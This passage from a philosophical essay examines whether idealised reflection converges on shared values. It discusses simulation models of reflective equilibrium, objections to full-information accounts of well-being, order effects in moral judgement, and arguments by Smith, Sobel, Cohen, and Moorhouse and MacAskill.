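A simulation study in the 2025 collection used this model to test the objection that reflective equilibrium fails to converge. It generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each connecting seven sentences, and gave each set two random starting positions. Of the resulting 26,000 set-ups, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 10,440 led to only one, and the rest, about 23%, led to more than one. In 2,444 of the pairs of starting positions, each position led to a unique equilibrium, and both reached the same one in 648 pairs, or about 27%.

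Few of the others would count as agreement in the ordinary sense, but positions can differ without conflicting, for instance if one person has a view where the other has none. The study therefore also measured how often two people could combine all their commitments without contradiction. This was possible for 7% of the pairs before reflection and 31% afterwards. Part of the increase came from people removing inconsistencies from their own views, because the study counted any pair as conflicting if one member's starting position was inconsistent. But about 17% of the pairs that began without a conflict ended with one, because the two people had found different simple theories.

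The study traced much of the increase in agreement to systematicity. When simplicity counts for more, fewer theories are worth considering, so people are more likely to choose compatible ones. This agreement is encouraging if simple moral theories are more likely to be right, but otherwise it may reflect only a shared preference for simplicity.

Some critics fear that reflective equilibrium could justify anything. To test this, the study took 30 further sets of arguments and tried every possible starting position (2,186 for seven sentences). In a typical set, 870 starting positions led to a full equilibrium, but only to 22 different ones, so most outlooks were unstable. But in all 30 sets, every sentence appeared in some full equilibrium and its negation appeared in another. Learning that only 22 outlooks are stable won't much help the altruist decide whether strangers matter if strangers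 matter in some of them and not in others. However, the results from a single starting position covered every sentence and its negation in only 8 of 30,879 simulations.

### Agents who start in the same place

In the model of Beisbart and colleagues, the route can affect the result only through ties, because at each step the person compares every possible theory or every possible set of commitments. Real people meet cases one at a time, as do the simulated agents in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model (*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, 2023). Each case has five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 possible cases. An agent's principle consists of a central example and a tolerance, which is the most a case can differ from the example and still fall under the principle. Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them.

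When a principle and an intuition conflict, the agent can change the central example, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the case. Agents with the same beliefs can choose differently among these options. Suppose two friends share a principle about when it is all right to break a promise. They judge cases by whether the reason was urgent, important and unforeseen, and whether the person explained herself beforehand. Their central example is a promise broken for an urgent, important and unforeseen reason, without explanation beforehand, and they tolerate one difference from it. Then they hear of a woman who cancels a dinner a month ahead because her sister has moved her wedding to that day. Her reason is important and unforeseen but not urgent, and she has explained it. The case differs from their example in two ways, yet both friends feel that she did nothing wrong.

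Each friend makes the smallest change to the central example that will cover the case. The first drops the requirement of urgency, and the second adds an explanation. They now agree about the dinner. But if a man fails to turn up, without explaining, because he was offered a concert ticket at the last minute, the first friend's principle excuses him and the second's doesn't. Neither friend has made a mistake by the rules of the model.

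Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran the model with groups of ten agents who couldn't communicate, and designed it so that each agent was certain to reach an equilibrium. When the agents started with different principles, they ended on average with close to ten different equilibria. Starting with the same principle greatly reduced this divergence, but the agents still tended to diverge, and they diverged more when more of the cases came with intuitions. This is because each conflict between an intuition and a principle forces a choice, and more choices give the agents more chances to separate. Agents who preferred to adjust their tolerance stayed closer together than those who preferred to change the central example, mainly because there are fewer tolerances to choose from.

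The agents agreed most when they shared a starting principle, a way of handling conflicts, a ranking of features by importance, the proportion of cases they had intuitions about and the order in which they met the cases. Even then they didn't always agree. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried organising the intuitions around one key feature, as if all the agents were faintly aware of the same truth. This increased agreement only when the agents had intuitions about few cases.

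### What the simulations can show about people

The percentages in these studies are not estimates of how often people would agree, because the sentences in the first study have no meaning and a computer chose the arguments at random. People share needs, upbringings and languages, so their starting judgements overlap far more than random ones do. But they also have many more than seven judgements. With a hundred sentences there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible positions, which leaves much more room for ties. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested four versions of the model in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. They could draw no general conclusions about its performance because its behaviour depends too much on the weights, the number of sentences and other details of the set-up.

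Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that their simplifications make equilibrium easier to reach, so real people should find it harder. This is persuasive about whether each agent reaches equilibrium, but less so about whether different agents agree. Their agents never reopen a case they have decided, so they are sure to finish, but their early choices are permanent. The friend who excused the man with the concert ticket might well decide that her principle was wrong and reconsider her judgement about the dinner.

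Still, these models show that the method does not guarantee convergence, since people can follow a reasonable version of it without error, from the same starting point, and reach different equilibria. Anyone who expects actual people to converge therefore has to appeal to something besides the method, such as human nature, the truth about value or the influence people have on each other.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter have since studied the last of these in their paper for the 2025 collection. As Brun and colleagues describe the model, agents tell each other how they have classified cases, and an agent whose principle and intuition conflict can follow the precedent that others have set. Groups that communicated more were more likely to converge on one principle. This is probably closer to how people come to share values, but agents in the model follow a precedent because someone set it, whether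 or not that agent judged well. The twins who read the novel at different times might also come to agree if they talked every evening, but whether they agreed on altruism or egoism could depend on which of them spoke first.

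## How the order of learning and experience can change the outcome

Models of reflective equilibrium track a person's judgements and principles, but most accounts of idealised reflection also give her new facts and experiences. Her response to them can depend on the form in which she receives them and on her earlier experiences. Between 1988 and 1995, David Velleman, David Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb all criticised the fully informed self on which accounts like Brandt's and Railton's rely. They doubted that anyone, however improved, could take in everything she would need to know and still give one clear answer.

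### The same fact in different forms

In "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'" (1988), Velleman argues that a fact's effect on someone's desires depends on how they represent it. A woman deciding whether to give up smoking can think of the risk as a percentage or remember her uncle dying from it. Both may be accurate, but the memory may move her far more. If so, there is no definite answer to what she would want after facing the facts unless we specify how she represents them.

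Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, found that wording alone can have a large effect on people's choices. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nothing were done. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% preferred to save 200 for certain. Another group had the same choice described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% preferred the certain outcome.

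Brandt's demand for vividness doesn't favour either description, because we can picture 200 rescues as vividly as 400 deaths. If we gave the ideal person both descriptions, she would see that they describe the same programmes and that she should make the same choice either way, but she would still have to decide whether to gamble. If she leans towards whichever description she read last, her choice will be consistent but will still depend on the order in which she happened to read them.

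Velleman's second objection is that nobody could know everything without large changes to her psychology, and many different changes would make it possible. For example, a man who forgives easily because he forgets easily could acquire a perfect memory, or he could keep his poor one and have an assistant who looks things up for him. With a perfect memory he might want revenge for old wrongs, while with the assistant he might never think to ask about them, even though he has access to the same facts either way. So "what he would want if he knew everything" may have several answers, depending on how he came to know it.

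### One person and many lives

In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), Sobel asks how the ideal person could find out what each of her possible lives would be like. She could read reports, but some experiences seem to teach people things that no report can. She could instead live the lives one after another, remembering each, but then the earlier lives would affect how she experienced the later ones. Sobel gives the example of first kisses. Someone who remembers many from earlier lives cannot experience the next one as she would have if she had never kissed anyone.

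The order in which people have experiences can change what they learn from them. A fisherman who has never left his island may be content there partly because it has never occurred to him to live anywhere else. A woman who has already worked as a surgeon in three capitals can't learn what his life is like by moving to the island, because she would find the evenings long and know what she was missing. If she lived on the island first, she could learn what his contentment was like, but her life there would then affect how she saw the capitals.

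Loeb's "Full-Information Theories of Individual Good" (1995) raises more practical worries. Learning enough would take lifetimes, and the learning might itself leave a person bored, bitter or indifferent. Someone who spent her fortieth life as a gardener might find it dull only because she had already lived so many others. We would then learn something about the procedure from her reaction, but very little about gardening.

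Rosati argues in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) that some lives require a person to change in ways that would affect how she compares them. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, gives the example of someone who chooses liquorice ice cream over peach and keeps the tastes she had before. But choosing between a life in which she is sensitive to other people's feelings and one in which she stays stubbornly obtuse will affect what she can feel. To appreciate either life fully, she would normally have to be a certain kind of person already. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so "chameleon-like" that she had no settled personality on which to base a preference.

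Rosati also thinks that a person may not care what such an adviser wants. Suppose a man freely points out his friends' faults. His fully informed self needs empathy to understand how this makes them feel, and with that empathy will probably want the man to be more tactful. But if the man has no empathy himself, he may be as unmoved by this as a man who hates chocolate would be to hear that a chocolate-loving version of himself wanted him to order the chocolate pie.

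How damaging this is depends partly on what "fully informed" means. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that trying to imagine an ideal adviser leads to awkward problems, not that such an adviser is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options. Rosati might accept an account that required only what a person is capable of knowing. Some subjectivists do require less than full information. As Sobel points out, Bernard Williams required only freedom from false beliefs, and Lewis only accurate powers of imagination.

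These lighter requirements help with the fisherman, since nobody would have to live his life to choose her own. They help less when an ordinary choice would change the chooser's character. A woman deciding whether to have a child can picture herself as a mother who adores her daughter, or as someone without children who treasures her freedom. To picture either life accurately, she has to imagine caring about things she would hardly care about in the other.

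Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, thinks the objection succeeds against the fully informed self as philosophers usually describe it. In his summary, a person who wants to know the best way to experience an event would have to compare conflicting points of view that she can't occupy at the same time. She may not need to occupy them at the same time, since people can compare strawberry with chocolate by tasting one, remembering it, and tasting the other. But a point of view is harder to remember than a flavour. A man who made a pilgrimage at twenty and lost his faith at thirty may remember every mile and still be unable to recall the journey without an embarrassment he didn't feel at the time.

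### Forgetting each life before the next

Sobel considers a fix in which the ideal person forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all her memories at the end. She would then come to each life fresh. She could be the contented fisherman with no idea that she had once been a surgeon, and the first kiss in each life would feel like her first.

Problems arise when she recovers her memories. If she keeps the character she had before she began, she will look back on the lives from her starting point of view, and may see the obtuse life as cruel and the religious one as deluded, although neither seemed so from inside. If the lives have changed her character instead, we need to know which changed it most, and the answer could depend on the order in which she recovers her memories. Asking for a verdict at the end of each life would not avoid the difficulty, because the verdicts would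 probably conflict. She might recommend monastic life after living as a monk, for example, and gambling after living as a gambler. We would then need a way to combine verdicts that were each based on close knowledge of one life.

Sobel also suggests that so much experience might drive the ideal person mad, or make her think her actual self so pathetic that it would be better off dead. *Against utilitarianism*, a post by the essayist Gwern that explains Sobel's argument and surveys the replies, calls these suggestions anthropomorphic. A human might break down from remembering a thousand lives, but a mind built to hold those memories needn't. This is a fair reply to the worry about madness, though such a mind would be less like the person whose lives it is judging.

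Gwern's main objection is that Sobel expects the judge never to err. If it may err, it can work from incomplete information and sometimes contradict itself, as every real judge does. Someone who wants advice can accept this, since a careers adviser who has never been to sea may still know enough to talk a boy with weak lungs out of joining the navy. But an idealising subjectivist thinks the ideal self's verdict makes a life good for the person. She can say that the judge sometimes errs only if some better judge would have reached the correct verdict, and she would have to say who that better judge is.

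Other replies deny that the ideal person needs to live all these lives. Gwern reports that Anton Tupa argues in his 2006 doctoral thesis that a judge could assess a life perfectly by knowing the facts about it, without adopting its point of view. Tupa finds it hard to see how knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. If he is right, the order of the lives doesn't matter, because the ideal person never lives them. But Sobel's own defence of idealisation, published fifteen years after he raised these difficulties, depends on giving a person an emotional as well as an intellectual forecast of her options. If facts alone are enough, that defence loses its point. Sobel says it would damage full information accounts if there were no intelligible way to provide such a forecast, though he still considers accounts based on informed desires the most plausible available.

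In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her motives. The tactless man may wish he were kinder, even if he has little empathy now. If so, his fully informed self's advice to be tactful rests partly on an ideal he already holds. This reply helps if he has such an ideal, but Rosati can still ask about a man who likes himself as he is.

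The forgetting repair works best for the narrower question of how pleasant each life feels to the person living it, because the answer doesn't depend on who remembers the life. The ideal person could compare lives in pairs, repeating each as often as she liked, and different judges who had lived the same lives should agree about which felt better. A person who cares only about how her life feels could take their advice. But the altruist who might read the novel can grant that egoists' lives feel more pleasant and still want to keep giving money to strangers.

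### A self too large to understand

A self that knew everything might want things for reasons it couldn't explain to the person it grew from. Suppose a woman would choose a meadow full of puppies, but a galaxy-sized brain that developed from hers tells her to fill the world with light bouncing between microscopic mirrors.

Her difficulty is worse if the order of her development affects what she ends up valuing. Suppose a second galaxy-sized self grew from the same woman and learned the same things in a different order. It thinks the mirrors are worthless and wants vast, silent crystals. She can't judge which self has the better argument, because she can't follow either one. She also can't choose the self that is more like her, since by this stage neither is much like her.

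She might do better to consult a more modest adviser, such as a ghostly version of herself that can visit any time and place, watch other people's lives up close, and replay events to see what would have happened if she had acted differently. The ghost has endless patience but is no cleverer than she is. If it told her not to take a job, she would probably listen, and it could explain why. We could then let it copy itself, alter its own mind and build whole civilisations of advisers. With each step it would learn more and she would understand less of what it told her, but there would be no clear point at which it stopped speaking for her.

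Shemmer describes a man whose fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion, which the information permits but doesn't require. The informed self now wants the actual man to convert too. Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable for the man to do so, even if he knew that his informed self wanted it. He proposes that the informed self should give only advice it could justify to the man or, failing that, to someone he has good reason to trust. This would rule out advice that rested only on the order of learning. For example, if the informed self converted because it read the lives of the saints before it read their critics, it could hardly offer that order to the man as a reason to convert.

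Shemmer admits that the restriction has a drawback, because he thinks an account of well-being that includes it gives answers that don't match our ordinary idea of what is good for a person. The restriction would also leave the informed self with little advice to give wherever the information is compatible with several ways of life, and those are the cases in which the man most needs help.

### A model with two experiences

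A small invented model shows how order can matter even when nobody makes a mistake or misses anything. Let w be the weight a person gives to solitude, from 0 (she doesn't care about it) to 1 (she cares about nothing else). She starts at w = 0.5. Experience X, a month alone in a mountain hut, moves her weight halfway to 1. Experience Y, a month in a crowded and cheerful house, moves it halfway to 0:

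X: w becomes (w + 1)/2

Y: w becomes w/2

If she goes to the hut first, the weight she gives solitude rises to 0.75, then falls to 0.375 after the house. If she goes to the house first, it falls to 0.25, then rises to 0.625 after the hut. She has both experiences either way, but she ends up caring more about company in the first case and more about solitude in the second.

However often she repeats the experiences, her values never settle, so what she values depends on when we ask. If she alternates between the hut and the house forever, her weight approaches a cycle in which it is 2/3 after each stay in the hut and 1/3 after each stay in the house. If she starts at 1/3, the hut takes her to (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3, and the house takes her back to 1/3.

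Long runs of one experience make the effect larger. Her weight on solitude is about 0.001 after ten stays in the hut followed by ten in the house, and about 0.999 if the order is reversed. After twenty months in the same two places, she is either almost indifferent to solitude or interested in almost nothing else, depending on the order.

Her starting values, by contrast, hardly matter in this model. Suppose her sister starts at 0.9 and has the same experiences in the same order. Each experience halves the difference between their weights, so the initial gap of 0.4 shrinks to 0.1 after two experiences and to about 0.0004 after ten. Two people with very different values can therefore converge if they share a sequence of experiences, even though either of them would have ended up with different values after a different sequence. When old friends come to value the same things, the cause may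 be good reflection or simply shared experience.

All this depends on the rule that every experience moves her halfway, which makes her latest experience count for half of her final weight, the one before it for a quarter, and so on. Suppose instead that the first experience moves her halfway, the second a third of the way, the third a quarter, and so on. Then her weight is always the average of her starting weight and everything she has experienced, with X counting as 1 and Y as 0. After one stay in each place she returns to 0.5, whichever came first. So order can stop mattering if a person counts early and late experiences equally. But the average still depends on how often she has had each experience, so someone has to decide how many months an ideal person should spend in the hut.

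Unlike in the model, a real person's first experience can also affect how they interpret the second. For the student who spent one summer on a farm and one at a newspaper, the first summer had the lasting influence. In the model, the later experience has more influence, and we don't know which pattern is more common when people change what they care about for its own sake.

### When order shouldn't matter

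The standard theory of how to learn from evidence leaves no room for effects like these. A Bayesian, who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, multiplies the odds she gives a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a buyer thinks it equally likely that a used car has and hasn't had a crash, so the odds are 1. Fresh paint on one door is three times as likely if it has. A clean service record is half as likely if it has. If she notices the paint first, she calculates

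1 × 3 × 1/2 = 1.5,

and if she reads the record first,

1 × 1/2 × 3 = 1.5.

In either case, she ends with odds of 1.5, or a 60% probability of a crash. This doesn't require the two pieces of evidence to be independent. If they are related, the ratio for the second must allow for the first, but the product is still a single number that measures how much better the hypothesis predicts all the evidence.

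The result holds only if the evidence is the same. If the seller produces the record only after the buyer asks about the paint, she also learns something from his timing. Similarly, two people who have "the same" experiences in different orders may learn different things. A month in a hut may teach someone what relief is like if it follows a year in a noisy flat, but what dread is like if it follows a year of loneliness.

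With this qualification, order effects mean something different to a realist and an anti-realist. Suppose solitude has a value independent of anyone's attitudes, and the hut and the house provide evidence of it. If two people have the same evidence and the same initial opinion, but one ends at 0.375 and the other at 0.625, at least one of them has misused the evidence. The disagreement doesn't show which one, and both may be wrong. A realist can also think that some orders are better than others. Someone who studies calculus before algebra will probably misunderstand it, and someone who reads a cynical book about love before being in love may misunderstand love. But the realist needs a reason, other than liking the conclusion, to think that a particular order leads to understanding.

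If there is no independent truth about the value of solitude, neither person has necessarily made a mistake. One cares more about being alone than the other, much as someone may love Lisbon because she saw it before Rome, and can love it no less when she knows this. But people sometimes object to order effects in their own attitudes. A woman who learns that she preferred a flat only because she saw it straight after a damp one may want to visit it again. She thinks the order of the viewings is irrelevant to which flat she should live in, so she has made a mistake by her own standards. An anti-realist can correct for order when a person objects to its influence, but has no general reason to do so when she doesn't mind.

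### Order effects among philosophers

Experiments suggest that the order in which cases are presented influences moral judgements, even among people who reflect on them for a living. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave an online test to more than 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, about 750 academics from other fields and about 1,400 non-academics. Participants rated the actions in a series of invented cases from extremely good to extremely bad, and the researchers varied the order of the cases to see whether the ratings changed.

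Some of the cases were trolley cases like *Switch* and *Bridge*. Participants who first read about putting someone in the trolley's path judged diverting the trolley more harshly, and so were more likely to rate the two acts the same. Philosophers showed order effects about as large as the other groups did. Similar effects occurred for cases about harming people and letting harm happen, and for cases in which two people behave equally badly but only one has bad luck with the results.

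After presenting the cases, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants about general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a side effect. The order of the cases also substantially influenced which principles the philosophers endorsed. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium might then use such a principle to revise her other judgements, and so carry the effect of an arbitrary order into cases she hadn't yet considered.

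In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman repeated the trolley test and added a version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. They made some participants wait before answering, and encouraged them to think about variants of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects of order or wording. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who already knew the cases, said they had held a stable opinion about them, or claimed expertise on the issues involved.

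This replicates the earlier finding for trolleys, but the same researchers ran both studies. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2022) provides a partial independent check by testing expert ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases in judgement. The experts showed some of the biases too, though in some cases they did slightly better than the laypeople. So expertise may give some protection, but apparently not much.

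These studies compare groups that saw the cases in different orders, so they can put a lower limit on how many people the order influenced but can't identify which ones. Suppose 60% of one group and 45% of an otherwise similar group endorse a principle. Then at least 15% of people would have answered differently in the other order. The share could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the group totals.

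The studies are good evidence that philosophical training and a little extra thought are not enough to remove order effects, but they are much weaker evidence about ideal reflection. The participants spent minutes on the cases, not years, and nobody told them how the order had affected their answers and then asked them to try again. They were also judging invented acts, and a person may change her verdict on a trolley case without changing what she cares about. The differences between the groups might have disappeared after a long discussion, just as the twins who read the novel at different times might eventually agree.

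A philosopher who learned about her own order effect could compare the two trolley cases and ask whether they really differ. If she decided that they should get the same rating, she would still have to choose whether to judge the diversion more harshly or the other act more leniently. She could try to imagine how she would have judged them in the other order, but she has already seen both, so she can't judge either one afresh.

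## Whether diverging outcomes undermine the authority of reflection

If the order in which a person learns things can change what she ends up valuing, we may doubt that any of the possible results should overrule what she values now. Call a route admissible if it meets every condition on ideal reflection. We can then put the doubt as an argument:

1. If a person's idealised values outrank her present ones, it is because idealised reflection would produce them.
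2. Admissible routes would produce incompatible values.
3. Neither the facts nor her starting values favour one of these routes.
4. Values can't gain authority from an arbitrary choice between routes.
5. So no single set of idealised values outranks her present values.

Suppose a newspaper offers the student a permanent job before she has spent a summer at either the newspaper or the farm. Her uncle tells her to refuse because after both summers she would value quiet, which is true if she goes to the farm first. Her aunt tells her to accept because she would value being where things happen, which is true if she goes to the newspaper first. Neither can appeal to the student's idealised values without first choosing an order, and nothing about farms, newspapers or the student favours one.

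The student's present values may still be poor, and she may still learn a good deal from reflection. She might discover in either order, for example, that she hates getting up early. The argument applies mainly to the view that idealised values make things valuable for her. If they are only evidence of an independent truth, divergence limits how good that evidence can be. Suppose exactly one of two results is right and half of the admissible routes lead to each. Someone who takes a route at random has a 50% chance of ending with the right values, however carefully she reflects. If 90% of the routes lead to the same result, her chance is 90% or 10%, depending on whether that result is right, and she can't find that out by counting the routes.

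### Whether fully rational people would agree

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* argues that all fully rational people would want the same things, which is a reason to reject the premise that admissible routes diverge. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) explains why his theory needed this claim. True beliefs aren't arbitrary, but desires are neither true nor false, so two people can have well-informed, coherent and unified desires and still want quite different things. If what is desirable depended on such idiosyncrasies, morality wouldn't be objective. He therefore held that something is desirable only if everyone whose beliefs and desires were beyond reasoned criticism would want it. On this view, if there is nothing they would all want, nothing is desirable and nobody has a reason to do anything.

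To answer the argument from divergence, it would be enough if all of one person's routes of reflection led to the same values, even if the two brothers with the dishonest cousin ended up with different values from each other. Agreement among all rational people would be more than enough, since it implies that each person's own routes agree too.

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, examines how much agreement Smith needs. The agreement must be specific, since nearly everyone wants to live well and agreeing on that settles very little. Yet it can't require everyone to have the same tastes. Smith prefers beer to wine and doesn't think a rational wine drinker would change her mind. He treats tastes as part of a person's circumstances, so the two can agree that anyone who likes wine has a reason to visit a good wine bar.

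Sobel replies with Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard's dislike of spinach is a taste, since he is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he doesn't want to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. Fully rational people would have to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and share all their ideals. This includes personal ideals, such as wanting to dress fashionably even after one stops caring about fashion. The altruist holds her concern for strangers as an ideal, because she wants to go on giving even if she stops caring. After reading the novel, she might regard generosity as a taste that suits some people. Smith needs full rationality to remove disagreement both about strangers and about whether concern for them is a taste or an ideal.

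In *Converging on values*, Hubin (1999) is also pessimistic about convergence. He concludes that if people have reasons for action at all, either Smith has misunderstood what those reasons are or those reasons can differ from one rational person to another.

In Smith's defence, *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) compares desires with a priori beliefs, which people can justify by thought alone, as in logic and mathematics. Smith suggests that an a priori belief is true because we would all converge on it in reflective equilibrium. On this view, we have as much reason to expect maximally coherent desires to converge as maximally coherent a priori beliefs. This is a fair challenge to anyone who takes it for granted that a priori beliefs would converge but dismisses the idea that desires would. But two people who get different totals for a column of figures can nearly always find the mistake,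 whereas two people who disagree about egoism often can't. Philosophers' a priori beliefs don't converge very well either, so the comparison may be a reason to doubt both kinds of convergence.

Smith now thinks his original route led to a "dead end", and he argues instead from what it is to be an agent. A person can know by reflection alone that she exists, and Smith thinks she can know this only if she is an agent, able to find out about the world and satisfy her desires in it. He then argues that all reflective agents are subject to deontological requirements, which concern what kinds of act a person may do as well as how good the results are. If he is right, the altruist has some duties that no order of reading could remove. But the student would probably have the same duties on a farm as at a newspaper, so they wouldn't settle where she should work. A critic can also point to an egoist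 who knows a great deal and gets what she wants, and ask what she is doing badly as an agent.

### How much agreement to expect

In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether most people with power in a future with very advanced AI would converge on an accurate view of what is good and want to act on it. They think this is unlikely, even under reasonably good conditions.

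People already agree widely that health and wealth are good, but Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this weak evidence, because both are useful for almost any purpose. One parent may value only pleasure for its own sake, and another may value getting what one wants, but both will vaccinate their children. If technology allowed each to design the best possible life, the first might choose a steady bliss with hardly any wants to satisfy, and the second would see little point in such a life.

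They add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who set out from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. This comparison assumes that reflection resembles wandering. Two people walking to the same town from opposite sides will be closer together after a hundred miles than after ten metres. The comparison therefore shows why present agreement needn't last, but it gives no independent reason to expect divergence.

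Their more persuasive argument is about what they call free parameters, the questions that a general moral view leaves open. Suppose two people become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain. They must still decide which experiences are the most pleasant, including experiences nobody has had yet, and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. If there is no independent truth about the value of these experiences, it would be surprising if they agreed. The process of reflection also has free parameters, such as how much weight to give simplicity. Highly intelligent AI advisers could correct people's errors of fact and logic, but people who began differently, or chose to reflect differently, might still reach different conclusions.

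This pessimism is mostly about exact agreement, because Forethought's essay assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. One person deciding how to live often doesn't need exact agreement. If one of the altruist's possible selves thinks music is the greatest pleasure and another prefers gardening, both can still tell her to send money to a famine appeal. The argument from divergence matters in practice only if her possible selves disagree about something she has to decide.

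### An independent truth

A realist can accept that different routes of reflection lead to different values but deny that the choice between them is arbitrary. If the welfare of strangers matters, a route that leads to altruism is better in this respect than one that leads to egoism, whether or not anyone can tell. Similarly, if two surveyors draw different maps of a coast, the better map is the one that matches the coast more closely.

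This reply gives authority to correct values, and so to idealised values only if they are correct. If the altruist is already right about strangers, her concern for them has authority without reflection, and further reading could only mislead her on this point. The realist has therefore given up the premise that reflection itself makes idealised values outrank present ones.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs if moral realism is true, but perhaps less likely to act on them. An independent morality could require things very far from what people already want. People may avoid learning what it requires if moral beliefs necessarily motivate, or learn it and carry on as before if they don't. Someone buying her partner a birthday present might suspect that after years of reflection she could no longer justify spending the money on him rather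 than on a stranger, and buy the present anyway. Her choice doesn't show that the reflective verdict lacks authority, because she could accept its authority and still not follow it.

A subjectivist, who can't appeal to an independent truth, might instead declare one process of reflection correct for everyone. Forethought points out that this fits badly with the usual reason for being a subjectivist, which is doubt that such matters have objectively correct answers. Someone who preferred another process could ask why she should follow this one. Her own standards can rule out some processes, for instance if she thinks she should hear both sides before making up her mind, but the student has no view about whether farms should come before newspapers.

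### What all the routes share

If there is no way to select a single route, perhaps authority belongs to the conclusions that all admissible routes share. On this view, a person makes a mistake by pursuing something that every possible idealised version of them would reject, even if those versions disagree about much else. Yudkowsky applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole, proposing to look for what people's extrapolated wishes agree on.

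How much this settles depends on the pattern of the disagreements. Suppose two women each inherit money that they could give to famine relief, a hospice or a theatre, or burn. Each has three admissible routes, which would lead her to rank the options as follows, from best to worst.

| Route | First woman | Second woman |
|---|---|---|
| A | famine relief, hospice, theatre, burning | famine relief, hospice, theatre, burning |
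| B | hospice, famine relief, theatre, burning | hospice, theatre, famine relief, burning |
| C | famine relief, hospice, theatre, burning | theatre, famine relief, hospice, burning |

The four options form six pairs. The first woman's possible selves agree about five of them and leave open only whether famine relief is better than the hospice. If she was planning to give to the theatre, she has made a mistake, because all of them would prefer either of the other two causes. The second woman's possible selves agree only about the three pairs that include burning the money. She can conclude only that she shouldn't burn it, which she already had no intention of doing.

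Letting a majority of her three possible selves decide wouldn't help the second woman. Two prefer famine relief to the hospice, two prefer the hospice to the theatre, and two prefer the theatre to famine relief. Her preferences would then be circular, like those of the traveller choosing between three cities.

Adding an admissible route can reduce what all the routes share but can never increase it. If one more route led the second woman to want most to burn the money, her possible selves would agree about nothing. A defender who ignored rare results and asked for agreement among, say, 90% of routes would have to justify that figure and explain how to count routes. If reading the same books on a different day counts as a separate route, the defender could get almost any result by multiplying routes.

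Her possible selves might also compromise. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people with different values can often gain a great deal by trading, particularly if they want different things. The second woman could divide her money between the three causes. But some aims don't combine. In one of their examples, two people both care most about worship but worship different gods, so they have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist. The outcome of bargaining also depends on each side's power and on what happens if they fail to agree. Possible selves have no power and nothing to fall back on, so we would have to decide how much power to give each one and what would happen without an agreement.

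A more relaxed reply is that idealised values can be vague in the way baldness is. No exact number of hairs marks where baldness begins, yet some men are clearly bald. Similarly, a person's idealised values may be indefinite at the edges and still clear enough to guide her. This is reasonable for the first woman, who can give to either of two good causes without much worry. It is less convincing for the altruist if half of her routes lead to altruism and half to egoism. A borderline man is neither clearly bald nor clearly not, whereas each of her routes leads to a definite answer, and the answers conflict on the question she most wants to settle.

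Someone whose reflection could lead to different values could let her possible idealised selves overrule her wherever they all agree, and keep her present values everywhere else. She would then drop a charity that all of them considered useless, but go on giving to strangers if they disagreed about that. The argument from divergence doesn't count against this policy, since the policy gives no single set of idealised values authority over her present ones. But it can produce inconsistent preferences. Suppose she now ranks the theatre first, famine relief second and the hospice third, and her possible selves agree only that the hospice is better than the theatre. If she accepts this correction and keeps her other preferences, she will prefer the hospice to the theatre, the theatre to famine relief, and famine relief to the hospice. To be consistent, she must also give up one of her other two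 preferences, and her possible selves don't agree on which.

### Present values have a history too

In "Paradoxes of Conviction", a lecture in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen discusses how his own convictions depended on his history. As a student at Oxford, he came to accept a distinction between analytic truths, which are true because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. Philosophers who studied at Harvard, where W. V. Quine had attacked the distinction, tended to reject it. Cohen thought he would probably have rejected it too if he had gone there. This disturbed him, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to believe that the distinction is sound.

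Present values also depend on the route that led to them. The altruist might never have become one if her parents had admired thrift more than generosity. So if idealised values lose their authority because another route would have produced different ones, her present values may seem to lose theirs for the same reason.

The two cases are much alike as far as evidence is concerned. Cohen can't trust his view merely because he finds it convincing, since he would have found the opposite view convincing if he had studied at Harvard. Moorhouse and MacAskill apply similar reasoning to whole societies. People with modern Western values tend to see recent history as moral progress, but that history produced those values. If China had industrialised first, they suggest, modern values might have been less individualistic, and people would presumably have seen that history as progress too.

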